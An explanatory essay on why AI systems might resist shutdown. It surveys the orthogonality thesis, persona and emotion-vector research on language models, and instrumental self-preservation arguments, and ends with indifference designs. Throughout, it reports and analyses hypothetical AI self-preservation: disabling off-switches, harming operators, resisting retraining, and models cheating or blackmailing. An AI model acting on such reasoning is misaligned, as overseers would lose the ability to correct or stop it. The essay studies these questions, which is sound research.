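A machine might also avoid shutdown without a survival drive, because being switched off would interfere with some other goal. People often confuse this with wanting to survive for its own sake. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of a chatbot's behaviour in a shutdown test, "They want to survive like we do." When the journalist asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with an argument about subgoals that any sufficiently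 intelligent agent would work out. That argument may be right, but it describes a different motive from ours, since most people would still be afraid of drowning even if they had finished everything they meant to do.

### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is a more exact form of Zador and LeCun's idea that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

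He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. If the word also covered good judgement about what is worth doing, the sand-counter would be a contradiction. The "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

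The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose two people can see that a bridge is about to collapse. One runs to stop the traffic, while the other, who sabotaged the bridge, sits down to watch. If Hume is right, no further fact about the bridge would get the saboteur to stop the traffic unless it connected with something he already wanted.

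Many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent could have a desire strong enough to outweigh them. It could also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it could work so differently from us that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom needs only the weaker point that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, since he might be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

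The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, but people often mistake it for a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then rely on the much stronger claim that one is likely. Someone could write a chess program that tries to lose, but a person who buys a chess program can safely expect it to try to win.

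Bostrom agrees that we can make predictions. If the designers are competent, we can expect the system to pursue the goal they intended. A digital copy of a human brain may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. He also thought a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. It fits language models less well, because they are first trained on human writing.

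### Whether wisdom follows from intelligence

Many people feel that a truly intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless. The computer scientist Richard Loosemore turned this feeling into an argument. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses an imaginary AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness, and which decides to put everybody on a drip. He reasons roughly as follows:

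1. An AI clever enough to overpower us must know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities may be off, and it sometimes has to cut a search short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant, which is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself.

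Loosemore calls the assumption behind the story the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks an AI with such a contradiction in its design would notice it and repair itself.

The problem with step 2 is that whether the programmers' protest is evidence of a mistake depends on the AI's goal. The protest is excellent evidence if the AI is trying to carry out what they meant. An AI trying to produce as many smiling faces as possible learns from it only that the programmers disapprove. That AI can have any amount of humility about its own reasoning and still conclude, correctly, that the drip produces more smiles.

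A con artist may understand a lonely widower's hopes better than the man's own friends do, and he uses that understanding to empty the man's bank account. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at knowing what people value, but that ability is different from the motive of caring about what they value.

The obvious response is to make "do what we meant" the goal. Loosemore quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who answers that programmers have to build this goal into the system too, and can get it wrong. An AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do better by rewiring their brains than by improving the code. Loosemore asks why a system that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. That is a fair reply if the system cares about the checking itself, but Yudkowsky's worry still applies if it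 cares only about getting their approval.

Loosemore's other critics argue that a system acquires its goals early, while it still understands people poorly. Once it understands them well, it will use that understanding to serve the goals it already has, and it will want to change those goals only if they give it a reason to.

Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. He points out that the drip story assumes a logic-based machine with an explicit goal statement at its centre, and nobody has ever got such a machine to work at anything like human level, whereas there were about seven billion examples of the other kind of intelligence, in which goals are spread over many interacting parts and respond to context. Language models partly support his argument. Nobody writes a chatbot's values as a formula, and a current one asked how to make people happier is very unlikely to suggest a drip.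 But his seven billion examples are people, many of whom have knowingly done things that others begged them not to do.

#### Could a machine think its way to better goals?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) gives the most careful version of the objection. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI is dangerous as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise relies on *general* intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it. The second holds only for *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has.

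So the argument for danger relies on the superset claim, as do the reassuring replies to it. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to count grains of sand could one day ask why they bother. If a superintelligence has every human ability, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't question its goals too.

Müller and Cannon then consider a machine with only instrumental intelligence. A Go program that only chooses moves is not a threat. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and notice, for example, that it could bribe its opponent or that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a machine that can notice those things could presumably also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think any line between these two abilities is arbitrary.

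Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could question its goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine that wants paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one.

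Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine then gives up its paperclip goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

He also denies that the Go player misses a truth when it rejects the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If "utility" means Go games won, the sentence is false, and a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

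This reply is strong when a machine has one sharply defined final goal. Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because the possibility of such stable goals is part of what he is defending. He also observes that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are. A machine with vague and conflicting inclinations might be like us in this way, and an argument could then change which inclination it acts on. That would help Müller and Cannon's case, but the machine wouldn't necessarily act on the better inclination.

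For intelligence to make a machine good whatever its starting goals, Häggström thinks three things would have to be true:

- There are objective moral truths (*moral realism*).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (*moral cognitivism*, as he uses the term).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (*moral internalism*).

Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and each of the others 70% given the ones before it, would be only about 34% confident that all three are true. Even if they are, the outcome might not be good for us. Bostrom has pointed out that if only pleasure matters, it might be right to convert all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

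Others expect a superintelligence to be kind because of how companies are building AI. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the orthogonality thesis may be true of possible minds in general. But it argues that the thesis doesn't predict what a superintelligence descended from language models would be like, because such a system would carry the deep structure of human values. It also argues that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation and that betrayal is the exception.

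Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how much the parties need each other. Suppose two parties deal repeatedly and each gets 3 points a round while both cooperate. A party that cheats gets 5 points once, then 1 point a round because cooperation has ended. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is 50% or more. But if the cheat is capable enough to get 2.9 points a round alone, cooperating is better only if that chance is above about 95%. A machine far stronger than us would be in this position, so the general tendency towards cooperation is weak protection in the case that worries people most. The claim about inherited human values is more promising, and researchers can test it on existing models.

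### Motives learned from human writing

Most of the text that a language model learns from in pretraining is by or about people. Representing a frightened person's fear helps the model predict what that person will write next. A model can therefore acquire something like human motives without going through the evolution that produced them in people.

A common view treats a pretrained model as a simulator. The pseudonymous writer janus developed this view in 2022, as did Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In this view, as *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes it, the model spreads probability over the many characters who could be producing the text.

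An example with invented numbers shows what this means for survival. Suppose a passage begins with engineers telling a computer that they will switch it off at midnight. In the training text, 80% of such passages are technical documents, in which the computer does nothing. The other 20% are stories, and in half of them the computer resists. The model should then give resistance a probability of 10%. Now add a detail that is ten times as common in the stories, such as the computer having read a captain's private letters. The probability that the passage is a story rises to about 71%, and the probability of resistance rises to about 36%, only because the model's estimate of which character is speaking has changed.

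Companies then train the model to speak as one character, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona if their values are consistent. On this account, the assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers, and it may have picked up values its developers never intended.

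*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) states the idea in a form that can be used to make predictions. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, so people who talk to an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story. This would explain some odd behaviour that presumably nobody trained for. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that Claude told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer ...".

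*Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) summarises research showing that a model trained to produce harmful code without any context starts behaving maliciously. The effect disappears when the training examples include a request for such code. The model seems to generalise from the kind of character who would write each example. Someone who slips harmful code to a person who didn't ask for it is probably malicious, but someone who supplies it on request may just be obliging. If training only strengthened the habit of writing harmful code, the request should make little difference.

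#### Looking for the character inside the model

Researchers have also looked for these characters in the network's activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies principal component analysis, which psychologists use on test scores, to the patterns of activity recorded for a set of characters. In several models, the largest component lined up with the direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters, so the characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the usual assistant. Keeping a model's activity from straying too far along this direction roughly halved the rate of harmful replies in two open models and barely affected their general abilities, which suggests that the direction helps cause behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

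*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* also reports that models with this later training can recognise when they are producing their own text, while purely pretrained models can't. The paper suggests that the models are recognising the assistant. If so, a survival motive in such a model would most likely belong to the assistant character, and would depend on what the training text and the company's training imply about how that character feels about its own end.

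#### Emotion-like representations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns found in emotionally neutral text. This left one pattern, or *vector*, per emotion.

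The vectors appeared to follow meaning more than wording. For example, when the researchers gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, the vectors changed with it.

They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

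A correlation like this could arise even if the vectors didn't influence the model's preferences, so the researchers added a vector to the model's internal activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had picked half the time against some alternative would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the correlations from the first experiment closely predicted the effects of adding the vectors (r = 0.85). The researchers also found that the vectors affect how often the model cheats on tasks, resorts to blackmail or flatters its user.

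Sofroniew and colleagues call these *functional emotions* and stress that they don't imply any feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the functional comparison is only partly right. Human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, while Claude's are uniform and distinct. Animal emotions also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations mostly change its output.

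The objection limits what a forecaster can infer. A frightened person stays frightened for a while and neglects other things. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find a lasting emotional state like this in Claude, although the model can refer back to emotions from earlier in a conversation. So an active "desperate" vector is a good reason to expect Claude's next few steps to resemble a desperate person's, but a poor reason to expect a week of scheming. The study shows that a model trained on human text has internal representations that could make it act as if it dreaded being switched off, but it doesn't show that Claude does dread this.

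#### Whether the character is in charge

Training the assistant's character would do much less good if something else in the model made the decisions. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* considers whether the network is like an operating system that runs the character, or whether the character is a mask over something alien that chooses in its own way. If the network is like an operating system, shaping the character may be most of what developers need to do.

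Nobody has settled this, and the answer may change as training does. Reinforcement learning has been taking a larger share of computation, and it rewards results whether or not they suit the character. *The persona selection model* lists as open questions whether more reinforcement learning will make models less like personas, and how anyone would notice. The studies of the assistant axis and of emotions describe models at one stage, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a model trained with far more reinforcement learning will be as human-like.

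### Motives that reward training could produce

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so it produces tendencies that did well by the designers' scoring rather than the goal they had in mind.

Training can produce any attitude to being stopped. In a simple game, for example, a program might lose a point every second until it reaches an exit 20 seconds away. A pit 2 seconds away ends the game with a 5-point penalty. The program would lose 20 points by walking to the exit and 7 by jumping into the pit, so a well-trained program jumps. If the designer raises the penalty to 50 points, the program learns to avoid the pit. An onlooker might call the first program suicidal and the second afraid of death, but their training differed only in the size of the penalty.

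The forecaster needs to know whether a real system usually lost reward by stopping early during training. An agent rewarded for finishing long tasks may learn to work around whatever stops it, including an error message, a missing file or a person. A model rewarded for single answers has much less opportunity to learn this. Raters may also reward a chatbot for saying it doesn't mind being switched off, which trains the statement more directly than the behaviour.

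### Selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on machines having no evolutionary history, but machines may be acquiring one. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how often things get copied. AI systems vary, and developers build new ones from old ones, as Cursor did with Moonshot's model. People keep and copy the systems they like and withdraw the others.

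Selection can spread a trait without any system wanting to spread it. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in use have a trait that makes their owners slightly more reluctant to replace them. Each month owners keep 90% of those systems and 80% of the others, and they fill the gaps with copies of the survivors in proportion to their numbers. After 40 months about 53% of all systems have the trait. Systems with the trait might be reliable or charming, or they might make themselves hard to remove.

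Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes that the race between AI companies already subjects AI systems to natural selection. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry answers that the process looks much more like animal domestication, because people decide which systems get to "reproduce" and they choose friendly, cooperative and obedient ones, even obsequious ones in the case of ChatGPT.

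Domestication is the better description of the AI market today. Today's AI systems are also less likely than dogs to fear death, because dogs were bred from wolves that already wanted to live. But breeders can select only for what they can see, so a system that behaves well only when tested is as likely to be selected as one that always behaves well. Boudry's comparison also stops applying if AI systems begin to decide which systems get copied, or if copies spread without anyone's permission.

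There is little evidence so far that AI systems are selected for traits that keep them in use, and most of it concerns how much users like a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. Users' attachment kept the model in service for longer, although nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to achieve this. One episode isn't enough to show selection. Researchers would have to follow a trait through several generations of models and find that it spreads because the systems that have it last longer or get copied more. They would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that developers added the trait on purpose.

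The four origins predict different motives, and a forecaster can look for observations that would count against each prediction.

| Origin | Motive it predicts | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No survival drive by default, because machines didn't inherit one | Systems resist being stopped even though they learned nothing from human text, lost no reward by stopping and have no unfinished goal |
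| Human text | The motives of whichever character the model is playing, possibly including a fear of its own end | Resistance stays the same whatever character the model plays, or is just as common in systems that never learned from human text |
| Reward training | Whatever tended to earn reward, including either avoiding or accepting an early end | Systems avoid an early end just as strongly after training in which stopping early earned the most reward |
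| Selection | Traits that lead people, or other systems, to keep and copy a system | Over several generations, the systems that last longest are no likelier to have these traits than the ones that developers withdraw |

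## Inferring motives from the goals a system pursues

Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict part of its behaviour, even if we do not know where the goal came from. A courier who has to reach Lyon by noon will want fuel, whatever made her take the job. Several researchers think an agent would want to stay switched on for the same kind of reason, because it can rarely finish anything after its owner turns it off. It could then resist shutdown to achieve its goal, without any wish to live. This motive is called *instrumental self-preservation*.

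### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about a machine that sounds harmless. Omohundro (2008) claims that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. A later version, in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), has four premises:

1. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, and it takes whichever actions it expects to produce the most wins.
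2. It will win no games after someone unplugs it.
3. It can foresee the unplugging and do something to prevent it.
4. Its goal gives no weight to anything else, including the life of the person reaching for the plug.

The robot therefore tries to prevent the unplugging. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The first three premises are enough to give it some reason to resist. The conclusion that it would kill the roboticist also depends on the fourth, because a large enough penalty for harming people would outweigh the extra wins.

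Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might struggle to control. He points out that most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom assumes less than Omohundro does. He assumes an agent that has a final goal extending some way into the future and that could make success more likely if it still existed. Such an agent has a reason to survive, though Bostrom says only that it would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions.

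This is one case of his *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Besides self-preservation, his list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A forecaster could still predict these intermediate goals even if intelligence reveals nothing about an agent's final goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Bostrom expects the prediction to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. The prediction doesn't cover their methods, which may not occur to us.

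### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In his slides, the robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it's dead, so it must disable its off-switch.

Stuart Russell defended a precise version of his argument about a coffee-fetching robot in 2019, after Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published an article arguing that AI has no survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee, a person in the room has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

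If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, the robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Zador objected that other people would retaliate. If pressing the button brought a 2% chance that someone stopped the robot, pressing it would be worth only 0.98, and the robot would leave the person alone. Russell replied that this changes the problem he had defined. He was right about the problem as he defined it, but Zador was also right that the conclusion depends on pressing the button having no downside for the robot, which is seldom true outside a toy example.

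LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards, just as only a foolish carmaker would leave out brakes. In the numerical example, a penalty of 0.05 for switching off a person cuts the value of pressing the button to 0.95, which is enough to stop the robot from pressing it. But the penalty doesn't cover other ways of staying on. If the robot can lock the door without a penalty, it still gets 1 by locking it. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off-switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that an off-switch nobody can reach is one of the things he wants to avoid.

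They also disagreed about how often people choose bad objectives. LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as evidence that companies correct their mistakes. Russell took it as evidence that a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. On that reading, they agree about what an agent with a bad objective would do, but differ about how likely we are to build one and how much risk is tolerable.

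### Counting outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A very small example shows how their reasoning works.

An agent receives an order to shut down. If it complies, the only outcome is being off for good. If it stays on, it can reach any of k other outcomes and remain in whichever it prefers. Each outcome, including being off, gets a score between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution, so nothing in the set-up makes the agent dislike being off.

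The agent complies only if "off" has the highest score of all k + 1 outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to score highest, so "off" does with probability 1/(k + 1), and the best outcome is on the "on" side with probability k/(k + 1). The second probability is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3 and 99% when k is 99.

Shutdown counts as one option even though the world could turn out in countless ways afterward, because the agent can't choose among those outcomes. Suppose a great many outcomes could follow the shutdown, all equally likely, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Complying is then worth about 0.5 to the agent, which compares that with the best of its own options. When k is 3, at least one of the three beats 0.5 in 87.5% of cases, so the agent stays on more often than before.

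#### What the theorem proves

The actual theorem doesn't need random scores. Any four different scores, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to "off" and three other outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give "off" the 9, and the other 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues do the same with any *reward function*, a rule that assigns a reward to every state of the agent's world, by considering every way to reshuffle the rewards among the states. If the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many reshufflings favor the larger side as favor the smaller one.

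Shutdown is a special case, since an agent that is off can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of final outcomes by going any other way. Not going left is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's normal scoring.

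They also define *power* as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from a given position. If each outcome's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose freely among three outcomes has a power of 3/4. The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one of their counterexamples, an action leading to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of goals, and the alternative, with a power of 2/3, is optimal for the rest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, repeats the example under a heading about how seeking power can be a detour.

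The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent follows an *optimal policy*, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would earn it more reward.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next moment has no such tendency. If complying and refusing each lead to a single next state, a random goal favours either equally often.
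- "Most" means most reshufflings, with each one counted once.

The exact percentages apply only to the small example. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the larger side does at least as well in the vote. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more complicated worlds produce a stronger tendency. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to less idealised agents, but say that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

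### Trained systems and random goals

The theorem counts possible goals, including unlikely ones like that of the chess program that tries to lose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are less likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers succeed in making a system value obeying a shutdown order, the number of other goals they might have given it is irrelevant.

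But training doesn't always produce the goal that designers intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a well-known example in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers put it in a world with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. So a system's actual goal may differ from the intended one without being random, which is why it matters whether the system lost reward in training when it stopped early.

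Turner himself criticised the step from reward to goals in a 2022 essay, arguing that reward is not usually what a trained agent tries to get, and that the tendencies training strengthens may not form a consistent goal. A theorem about policies that maximise reward would then apply only loosely to trained systems. That same year he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the original result to several kinds of non-optimal decision-making. This addresses the objection that no real agent is optimal, but the extended result is still based on counting possible targets, not on which ones training tends to produce.

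In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks which choices an ideally rational agent would favour if its desires were random. He finds some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires intact or give it more choices later, but no comparable bias towards self-preservation or gathering resources as such. In the small example above, the agent tends to stay on only because doing so lets it choose among more outcomes. If being on gave it nothing further to decide, k would be 1 and the tendency would vanish. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic.

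#### Systems that don't maximise anything

All these arguments suppose that the agent evaluates its options consistently and takes the best one. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a reason to expect this, using the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep travelling between the three cities, spending money on each trip and never ending up better off. Omohundro expects that competitors will exploit such inconsistencies, and that a machine able to modify itself will remove them and so behave more and more like a perfect maximiser.

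Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that the pressure is so strong. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. They range from simple ones like thermostats to complicated ones like people. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for new ways to get houses tidied, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. If nobody had included a rule about the off-switch, the robot would do nothing when someone reached for the switch.

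Grace also points out that fixing an inconsistency doesn't always help. Someone might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If they notice that they treat oranges inconsistently and decide to value them the same as pears, their preferences still form a circle. She suspects such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones. Her point is therefore that some pressure towards maximising may exist, but someone has to measure how quickly it acts on a real system and how much of it would cause trouble.

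In August 2022, before companies greatly expanded training on long tasks, Grace expected customers to prefer systems somewhere in the middle, since a system that pursues a badly specified goal at all costs is unpleasant to own. That training moves systems towards the maximising end, but it doesn't make them maximisers in Omohundro's sense. An agent can treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle without having reasoned about its own future.

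#### How much a reason weighs

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to merge: that power, or staying switched on, would help agents reach a wide range of goals; that a wide range of agents would pursue these things; and that they would do so to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

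He then asks what kind of misalignment the third claim requires. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but that wouldn't lead it to take over the world. To do that, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that the loss hardly mattered. He thinks power-seeking theorems don't show that real systems will be like that. Turner and colleagues concede something similar, writing that they don't yet formally understand when an agent's pursuit of power would take power from others.

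Thorstad's evidence that language models will be more moderate is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question in a chat shows little about what it would do on a long task with tools.

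His distinction limits the argument for catastrophe more than it limits a forecast about shutdown. An agent that wants no wider power could still delay a shutdown by two minutes to finish saving a file. To predict that delay, we need to know only that the agent has an unfinished goal, a way to stay on, and no other goal that outweighs the benefit of staying on. The theorem makes it reasonable to check for these conditions in any system that pursues long-term goals, but we can't use it to work out how likely a particular system is to resist.

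### Telling the two motives apart

A survival drive and instrumental self-preservation can both make a system resist shutdown. But the instrumental motive varies with how shutdown would affect the system's goal, while a survival drive depends on whether the system itself continues to exist. The two motives would lead to different behavior in four cases.

| Case | An agent with only a survival drive | An agent with only an instrumental reason |
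|---|---|---|
| A copy will carry on the task | Resists, unless it counts the copy as itself | Has little reason to resist |
| The goal is already achieved | Still resists | Accepts, perhaps after checking the work |
| Shutdown itself serves the goal | Resists | Accepts, or shuts itself down |
| Engineers will give it a new goal and keep it running | Accepts | Resists |

**A copy will carry on the task.** Most people would not be comforted to know that a twin would finish their work after they died. Bostrom expects software to be different, because a program that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to care about any particular copy. If an agent is certain to succeed by staying on, and thinks its copy has a 95% chance, resisting shutdown raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, so a small drawback to resisting is enough to make it comply. Omohundro thinks that copied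 systems will usually still want to preserve themselves, partly because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Two copies may also get more done than one, which matters if the goal is to win as many games as possible but not if it is to deliver one cup of coffee.

LeCun argued that once a robot has brought the coffee it was sent for, it has no further reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. That works for tasks with a clear end, but Bostrom describes an agent that keeps running after it has made exactly the 32 paperclips it was meant to make, because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking uses nothing the agent values and there is nothing else it would rather do, it will keep checking forever. Even a small penalty for using time or electricity would eventually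 make it stop. An instrumental reason can therefore explain why an agent asks for ten more minutes to verify its work, but it is harder to explain that way why an agent still refuses to be turned off after somebody else has verified the work.

**Shutdown itself serves the goal.** A program whose goal is to minimize a building's electricity use might find that its own server uses more than the program saves, which would give it a reason to switch itself off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives another case, in which a weaker AI destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. This is the clearest of the four cases because an AI with a survival drive would try to keep running, while one that valued survival only as a means to its goal would shut down, and there is no uncertainty about copies or unfinished work to obscure the difference.

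**Engineers will retrain the system.** Bostrom thinks that for many agents, keeping the same final goals is more fundamental than survival. In Omohundro's example, someone wants the chess robot to play draughts as well, and it resists because it would play less chess. If it wins 100 games of chess a year now, but would win 50 after retraining and none if scrapped, it would rather stay as it is than be retrained, and rather be retrained than scrapped. It may therefore accept a new goal under threat, like Häggström's paperclip machine.

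A system with a survival drive would also prefer retraining to being scrapped, so offering that choice can't distinguish a survival drive from an instrumental reason to survive. A choice between retraining and being left alone is more useful, though the result also depends on what the retraining changes. A system that wants to survive in order to win at chess should welcome training that only makes it better at chess. And if a system's behaviour comes from a character learned from human writing, as the persona research suggests, that character might regard a change of values as a kind of death. In that case, we should expect a system with a survival drive to resist retraining that changes its values too.

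A system can have both motives at once, as people do. A surgeon may want to live because she enjoys life and also because her patients need her. A system with both motives would probably resist in the first, second and fourth cases. In the third, its behaviour would depend on which motive was stronger.

### Agents that would accept shutdown

If a system's reason to resist shutdown comes from its goal, designers can try to change the goal. The simplest way is to give the system short tasks that end. Grace notes that someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them should not spend time gathering resources to play better chess later. The main difficulty is that customers also want systems to run projects that last for months, and a system has a reason to resist shutdown if it would leave such a project unfinished.

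Another design is meant to make the agent indifferent to being shut down. On shutdown, the agent receives as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on, so it gains nothing by interfering with the switch. But it also gains nothing by protecting the switch, so it would have no reason to tell anyone if the wiring failed.

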